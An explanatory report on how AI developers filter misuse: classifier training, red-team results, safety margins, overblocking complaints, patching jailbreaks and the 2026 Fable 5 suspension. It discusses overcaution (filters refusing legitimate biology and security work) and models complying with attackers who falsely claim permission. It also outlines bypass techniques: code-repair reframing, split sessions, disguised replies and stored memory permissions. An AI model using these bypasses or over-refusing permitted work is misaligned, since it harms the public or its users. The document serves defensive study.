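Monitoring blocked requests works much better against attacks that need many attempts than against reliable ones. A jailbreak that succeeds on the first try produces no blocked requests, so the provider has to detect the harmful answers instead. Attackers can also spread their attempts across several accounts, which the provider must then connect. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

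### Training a safety classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules prohibit help with buying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories are meant to keep the filters from blocking a whole subject.

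A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples from these by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak styles, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

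The output classifier has the harder job, because it must judge a reply that isn't finished. Let y = 1 mean that the complete reply is harmful, and let t_1, …, t_k be its first k tokens. After each token, the classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t_1, …, t_k)

and the system stops the reply as soon as an estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough, however low the others are. For this reason, training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest one so far.

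Lowering a guardrail's threshold blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and could not exceed 5% for single requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, it could rise by up to 5 percentage points.

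### How much the first classifiers stopped

An early guardrail prototype held up against attack but would have refused too many ordinary requests for any company to sell it. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

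An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in the training data, compared with 14% for the same model with only its safety training. This test was automated and used a fixed set of attacks, so it was easier to pass than a test against people who adapt. Anthropic reports that someone found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system in a later bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

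To measure what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts used against the prototype. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%, so nearly all the protection on prompts like these came from the classifiers. The 16% figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model without safety training no longer gave the harmful details.

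### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with the ways people had got past the earlier filters. Some attackers scattered a request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its reply, which the output classifier had to assess without access to the request. The researchers replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request but takes about 50% more compute to run.

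They then reduced the computation by screening in two stages. The first classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one that needs more computation. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model has already computed. On a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The final decision combines the scores of the probe and the second classifier.

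Outside testers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
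| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves compute, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers also learn as they go, so their attempts aren't independent, and the guarded model and some of the rules changed between rounds.

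Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who the attackers are and what tools they use.

Even a filter that attackers can get past may limit the harm, because the disguises that defeat it can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Under two jailbreaks that disguised both requests and replies, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

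Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses classifiers in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a first classifier that detects dangerous topics such as biology and a second, more compute-intensive one that examines those conversations. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks are correct.

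Lowering the false-positive rate greatly reduces the number of mistaken blocks. The final system in the table refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 in that million were harmful, at least 400 of the blocks would still be mistakes, far fewer than 9,999.

A second filter can help in two ways, depending on how the developer combines it with the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and makes its errors independently:

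| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 in 100 | 9,999 |
| Block only if both filters object | about 2 in 100 | about 100 |
| Block if either filter objects | 1 in 10,000 | about 19,900 |

Blocking a request only when both filters flag it makes about half of the blocks correct, but misses twice as many harmful requests. People usually think of layered defence as letting either filter block a request, which nearly doubles the number of harmless users who get blocked.

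A two-stage system gets some of both advantages by making the first stage oversensitive. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged went through, and the users probably didn't notice the extra check.

Five blocked requests from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single blocked request, unless the user is a virologist whose ordinary questions all resemble the content the filter is meant to block. Reviewers therefore need to know why the filter blocked the requests as well as how many it blocked.

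### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Similarly, a classifier meant to prevent spoilers for detective novels might block any question about the last chapter, including how many pages it has.

The intended boundaries for cybersecurity have four levels. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as breaking into a system to test its security. They should allow plainly benign work such as debugging. Low-risk uses fall in between and include searches for software flaws that other available models could also find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these uses but still blocks a large fraction of them, and most of the margin is at this level.

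The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores a dangerous request at 0.95 and blocks everything above 0.5. A jailbreak has to lower the score by 0.45 to get through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the jailbreak has to lower the score by 0.75. A weaker jailbreak may still get a borderline request past the classifier, but not the dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch, and by Anthropic's account, the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June 2026 had only let through requests within the margin.

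When a classifier on Fable 5 triggers, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model, along with a notice. At launch the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A fallback inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does, and it limits an attacker to what the weaker model can provide.

How wide should the margin be? Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if qM is greater than (1 − q)B, or

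q > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as mistakenly blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. This policy would be right even though nearly all of those blocks would be mistakes. If a fallback reduces the harm of a mistaken block to a tenth, the threshold falls to about 0.001%.

The whole argument depends on M, which is enormous for a request that would help someone make a biological weapon but close to zero for one that any other model would answer just as well. Nobody can measure M well, so people who agree about the arithmetic can still disagree about the margin.

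### Complaints about overblocking

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from the first two days after launch. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its rights to use them.

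The guardrails also affected independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ran its main index, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks. Programs that used Anthropic's interface directly got a refusal instead, unless their developers had turned on the fallback.

The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI models and did not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, but researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and one called the safeguard "appalling". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

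A hidden safeguard has one security advantage: attackers get no notice when they trigger it, whereas they could use a visible notice to improve their next attempt. But honest users, who greatly outnumber attackers, can't tell an ordinary bad answer from one the safeguard has deliberately made worse.

Anthropic's strongest case for a wide margin is in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Research on a treatment can require the same work as research on a weapon. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen. A capable attacker can therefore present weapons research as work on a treatment. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

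In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for the biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks, which send a question to a weaker model instead of Fable 5, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how often.

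A large part of the original margin existed because the classifier was imprecise. That supports the critics' complaint that it blocked too much, but it also supports Anthropic's decision to start with a wide margin, if the only alternative was to wait. The second point may be little comfort to professional biologists, who still can't use the model for much of their work.

### The release pause of November 2026

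A harmful request that the classifier misses does more damage when the model is more capable. By the formula above, the developer should therefore block at a lower probability of harm, which means more false positives unless the classifier improves. Anthropic reports that for Fable 5.1 it widened the cybersecurity margin because the model was better at cybersecurity work, and updated the safeguards so that they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

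By late November, Anthropic had decided that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

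The pause is separate from a delay announced in the same essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

Pausing release is the bluntest access control, since nobody outside the company can jailbreak a model they can't reach. Anthropic gives weak filters as its reason for holding back its strongest models, which suggests that it doesn't trust safety training alone to make them safe for the public.

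### When layers fail together

Layers are most valuable when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If the same wording fools both, they miss 1%, and the second filter has added nothing. In general, with m_1 and m_2 for the chances that each filter misses a given wording,

P(both miss) = E[m_1] · E[m_2] + Cov(m_1, m_2)

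where the averages are over all the wordings that people use. The covariance is positive when wordings that fool one filter tend to fool the other. Here it can be as large as 0.0099, almost a hundred times the first term.

Filters trained on the same data probably share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that several classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak testing. Two classifiers that read only text ranked the exchanges more similarly than a text classifier and a probe, which reads the model's activations. Pairing the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers. All of them were trained on much the same examples, so the benefit seems to come from the probe's access to activations.

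An average miss rate is also misleading when attackers can choose their wording. Suppose 1% of wordings get past every layer. If 100 people each send a harmful request with a randomly chosen wording, about one of them succeeds. If that person posts the wording on a forum and the rest copy it, all 100 succeed. The filters' 1% miss rate was measured correctly, but on a mix of wordings that people no longer send.

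The central limit of a guardrail that all users share is that it fails for all of them in the same way. An input classifier calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. Unlike the model, it involves no random sampling, so apart from rounding it gives the same text the same score in every session. A prompt that gets past it once will keep getting past it, for any user, until the developer changes the classifier. The classifier is this consistent by design, however varied the model's responses are, whereas people who explain repeatable jailbreaks by mode collapse look for that consistency in the model. An output classifier is less predictable only because it scores the model's response, which differs each time.

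More training data can shrink the gaps in a classifier but not close them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a classifier learns an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless from examples, and no finite set of examples can define that boundary everywhere. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that finds weak points along such boundaries using only the system's responses. CNAS argues that attacks this strong push developers to block harmless requests too, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

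### Would randomised defences help?

A developer could vary the filter instead of using the same one for everyone. The system might choose one of several classifiers at random for each request, shift the threshold slightly, or make small random changes to the text before checking it. A jailbreak would then have to work against defences that the attacker couldn't predict.

Suppose a developer has five filters but runs only one at a time, and an attacker has found a wording that fools exactly one of them. The attacker succeeds whenever that filter is running and the model complies.

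| Arrangement | Success in one session | At least one success in five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces the filter that the wording fools | 100% | 100% |
| A random filter for each request | 20% | 67% |
| A random filter for each account, then kept | 20% | 20% |
| All five filters check every request | 0% | 0% |

Choosing at random for each request makes the jailbreak unreliable, but a patient attacker can still succeed by trying again. Fixing the choice for each account removes the benefit of retrying on the same account, and a wording posted on a forum would work for only a fifth of readers. But an attacker who opens five new accounts is back to a 67% chance of success.

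Running all five filters is the safest option in this example, but it takes five times as much computation as running one. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, running all five blocks 4.9% of them. Randomisation is therefore best understood as a substitute for more layers that takes less computation but has the same weakness. If the wording fools all five filters, every row of the table becomes 100%.

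How often that would happen depends on how different the filters are, and training the same kind of system several times may not make them different enough. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the strongest jailbreaks mostly stayed strong on separately pre-trained models. The tests used language models rather than filters, but a developer who randomised among near-copies of a filter would probably gain little. Cunningham and colleagues' probe suggests that it is better to combine filters that examine different things.

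Randomness does make it harder to learn from the system's responses. Against a fixed filter, one attempt shows whether a wording gets through. If the system instead picks one of five filters at random for each attempt, an attacker whose wording fools only one of them needs 14 attempts to be 95% sure of at least one success. If the provider also links sessions and suspends an account after three blocks, that attacker has a 49% chance of succeeding before suspension, compared with 100% against a fixed filter that the wording fools.

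An honest user's harmless request might go through in the morning and fail when repeated in the afternoon. Testers would also need many attempts to show that a jailbreak works, and the developer would need many more to show that it has stopped working.

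## Patching a known jailbreak and whether the fix holds

A patch is a developer's change to a model or its guardrails to stop a known jailbreak. Sessions on a hosted service share the same weights and guardrails, so a jailbreak that works in one session can work in others, and a single patch can protect them all. If the company behind Marta's assistant blocks her roundabout wording on Tuesday night, that wording stops working on Wednesday for her and for everyone else who copied it from the forum.

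The fix may not last, because people reword jailbreaks and later training can undo safety training. Some jailbreaks are requests for something the model is supposed to do, so the developer can't block them without also blocking honest users. That problem was central to a dispute in June 2026, when one reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for every customer.

### Forms of patch

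The company's simplest patch is to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to keep endings secret no matter how the reader asks. This needs no training, but it only helps applications that use the new system prompt, and the model may not always follow the line.

Retraining a safety classifier takes longer and covers everything behind it, which may include several models. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the classifier separate from the model because retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. They could retrain their classifier every week.

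Further safety training changes the weights, so it comes closest to removing the weakness. But it usually reaches users as a new version of the model, so programs that still request the old version don't get the fix.

Banning an account stops one user but leaves the jailbreak as effective as before. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some cybercriminals appear to use AI through compromised business accounts. Banning such an account could lock out the business as well as the criminal.

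The times in this table are rough.

| Patch | Time needed | What it covers | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours | Applications that use them | Changed replies to harmless requests |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Every session behind the filter | More false positives |
| Further safety training | Often months | The new version of the model | Needless refusals, possible loss of ability |
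| Account ban | Minutes | One account | Lockout of a stolen account's owner |

### Blocking a prompt, its variants or the weakness

A filter that matches Marta's exact sentence stops only copies of it, so changing one word might defeat it. A classifier trained on many paraphrases could also stop other roundabout questions. But the weakness remains if the assistant would still name the butler whenever an unfamiliar kind of question got past the classifier. To remove the weakness, the company would have to train the assistant to keep endings secret however the question is asked. It would then have to test the assistant on forms of question not used in training to show that the fix had worked.

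Many tests of patches show only partly whether the fix holds. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained models to refuse a disguised harmful request as they would refuse the plain version. The training used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak version, and the test used 100 other requests in the same jailbreak format. A good result on such a test means that the fix extends to new topics, which is what a developer needs against a universal jailbreak. It is weak evidence that the fix would stop a jailbreak that works in some other way.

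*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a broader result from a much smaller intervention, a trained prefix that adds few parameters to the model. On a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, this patch cut the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to 0%. The researchers had trained it earlier on a general set of harmful material, so it seems to have generalised to attacks it was not built for. However, a model that refused every request would also score 0%, so this figure means little without a count of false positives on the same patched model.

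### The Rapid Response experiments

The most direct evidence on variants of a known jailbreak comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Researchers had kept publishing defences meant to resist all jailbreaks, and other people had broken many of them within hours. Peng, Michael and colleagues therefore asked how well a developer could defend a model after seeing one successful example of each kind of attack.

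The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each protected by an input filter. For every strategy they prepared a variant, such as the same approach with an extra layer of disguise. They then gave another language model one example of each strategy and had it try 1,000 times to write imitations that made other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation.

Of the five patches tested, an input classifier fine-tuned on the imitations worked best. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the kinds it had seen and by 93.6% on the variants. So the fix generalised, though about one in sixteen of the variant attacks that had worked before still got through.

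Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations. A patch that added defensive text to every user's prompt beat the classifier when there were no imitations, but hardly improved as more were added. Rules that match text patterns worked very well against attacks of the same kind after one example, but their performance dropped much more on the variants.

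All five patches made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the fine-tuned classifier caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues caution that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise WildChat, the public collection that supplied the harmless requests for both training and testing. They also chose the variants themselves, and attackers who knew how the patch worked might find ones that are harder to block.

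### A quick patch or a thorough one

Suppose people on the forum use Marta's wording in 1,000 sessions a day, and it works three times in ten. The assistant then spoils 300 novels a day. If the company patches the wording after T days, and a share v of the successes continues afterwards, the total number of spoiled novels after t days is

300 · [T + v · (t − T)]

Suppose a quick patch takes one day and stops 93.6% of successful attacks, while a thorough one takes ten days and stops 99.6%, the percentages found in the experiments. After 30 days, about 860 spoilers would have got through with the quick patch and about 3,020 with the thorough one. The thorough patch's total would not be lower until about day 150. A sensible company would release the quick patch and keep working on the thorough one.

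This reasoning only suits harms that add up gradually, over many exchanges and a long period. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid patching may be inadequate if a single answer can do great damage, since even a one-day delay is then too long. Rapid patching also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues assume in their benchmark that someone can recognise a successful attack after the event.

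*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough, assumes a patch every 24 hours. Under that schedule, an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak might get answers to only a few questions before the fix, because planning an attack takes a lot of work away from the model. A paid tester with the same jailbreak could run through a prepared list of harmful requests in one go, which would make the patching look less useful than it is. The proposed solution is to edit each jailbreak that testers find into many versions and give them to different testers, so that the patching process runs more often during the evaluation.

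### Why fixes wear off

A classifier can become less effective without changing, because people start using different jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, the dataset of a 2023 study of prompts people shared online. Others came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates with a gap for the harmful request and voted on which ones worked.

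A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it each week on its own labels for that week's prompts, with no new human labels, solved most of the problem. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label every prompt.

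That is encouraging, because it suggests that shared jailbreaks changed slowly and mostly grew out of earlier ones. The method fails if a completely new jailbreak appears. If the detector labels it harmless, the next week's training will use that wrong label.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many different requests. It separates a suspicious prompt into the jailbreak and the request, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some computer-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed, so it may be most useful for alerting human analysts.

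The dataset is limited because Piet and colleagues had to use each JailbreakChat prompt's votes to simulate how often people used it, and they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who tests each new wording against the live filter could change jailbreaks much faster than hobbyists did in 2023.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the jailbreaks stay the same. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports this effect in open models that were trained further on harmless reasoning problems. The models often still identified a harmful request as one they should refuse, but then produced reasoning that justified helping. The problem appeared across model families and sizes. Adding a small amount of safety data to the reasoning training restored the refusals. Developers should therefore repeat their old jailbreak tests after every round of training,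 including training unrelated to safety.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way to get information that someone could use in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

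Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules treat giving access to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

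This stopped the jailbreak quickly and completely, because little more than a day after Jassy's call, nobody could use either model. Those who lost access included the partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. In his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and officials then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks considered a bypass to a cyberweapon plainly serious. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that none of this would have happened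 if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware repeats a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may have added to the government's concern. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, no patch to Fable 5's guardrails could have fully addressed the government's concern.

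In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

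In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12, before the letter, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but people close to the company describe a sudden ultimatum with no details. Sacks's claim that Amodei refused a fix could be true under either account, since Anthropic didn't believe there was anything dangerous to fix.

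Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked for repairs instead. The researchers then turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

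An attacker could benefit from a model's ability to repair flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But defenders also routinely find flaws, fix them and test. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defence.

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter shows how much defenders rely on these tools, but it is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself because, by Moussouris's account, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her to review it.

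Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether national security was really the reason for the controls. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military uses of the company's models. Export lawyers questioned whether the rules apply to a model that people use remotely without receiving a copy.

The main disagreement is over what the jailbreak unlocked. The public evidence suggests that it exposed ordinary code repair. The government's alarm would be easy to understand if it had exposed Mythos's ability to chain several flaws into a complete attack. Officials who had heard about the jailbreak the night before may not have been able to tell the difference, and a narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a wider one. Those are reasons for a short pause while someone checks, but this suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

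### What the new classifier fixed

On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

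In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is evidence that Anthropic blocked that prompt and close variants of it. If the remaining 1% consists of particular wordings, whoever finds one can probably reuse it, as with any filter that all users share.

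As a side effect, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that the organisations most in need of help would now get a weaker model for everyday defensive work and would never qualify for Mythos. In describing the side effects, Anthropic more or less concedes her original point that blocking the technique also gets in the way of people who use the same request honestly.

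Requests blocked by the patch go to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could also find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The patch may therefore have done little to keep an attacker from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. It would matter more if someone applied the same technique to harder code, where only a stronger model would find anything.

Overblocking can itself harm security, an effect that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls a "safety penalty". Talos gives the example of a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response.

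### The time between first use and fix

In the Fable 5 case, 19 days passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the announcement of the new classifier. Without the suspension, attackers could have used the technique for much of that time. This interval starts with a report, but the date that matters is when someone first uses a jailbreak to do harm, which the developer may never learn.

Public sharing makes a jailbreak more dangerous but also easier to study. On JailbreakChat, a developer could see the same list as everyone else, with the most popular prompts at the top. But how long a prompt stays in circulation is a poor guide to how long it works, because people go on copying prompts after a patch and some prompts never worked well. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, recalls that much of the early material was unverified and often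 failed.

Attackers' own records give better evidence of what they do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) presents Cisco Talos's analysis of prompt logs from computers that attackers had used to run AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Usually the attacker just claimed to have permission for the work, and the model complied. This happened with every model and platform in the collection. Talos found no sophisticated disguises.

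The sample over-represents careless attackers, because Talos found the logs after the attackers had exposed them by mistake. More careful attackers might use cleverer methods, or might find that simpler ones are enough.

A false claim of permission is hard to patch because professional security testers make the same claim truthfully, often in the same words, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the text alone. Blocking the claim would repeat the Fable 5 problem on a larger scale. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models "have to actually support" people who do this work for a living. Checking who the user is would address the problem more directly than further training on prompts.

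Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes two attacker habits that limit what a patch can do. Some attackers divided a project into pieces that each looked harmless, so there was no single bad prompt to block. Others saved a general permission in the AI tool's memory or settings. One fraudster stored an instruction to treat every target as approved in advance, which then applied to every later session. Training the model to resist the original wording would leave that stored instruction in place.

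A refusal can also come too late. One inexperienced attacker used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and ended up controlling nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model eventually refused, but only after it had written the basic program. A patch that made it refuse a day earlier would have been much more valuable than one that made it refuse a day later, but no attack success rate would show the difference.

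### Models that nobody can recall

A central fix works only if the developer still runs the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The company can release a corrected version, but it can't make people switch, and those who want the jailbreak to work have a reason to keep the old one. They can also run the model without any filter that came with it, or fine-tune away its refusals.

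Honest users can also undo a fix without noticing. A business that downloads a patched model and trains it further on its own harmless data may erode the safety training, an effect that *Self-Jailbreaking* shows in reasoning models. The original developer cannot repair that copy and may not know it exists.

An attacker can also get around a company's patch by switching to an unrestricted model. Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that refused and move to an uncensored one, which finished the job. Fixing a jailbreak on a hosted model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the hosted model can do things that freely available ones can't. Fable 5's lead may not last long, since Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match its abilities, and those of Mythos, within months.

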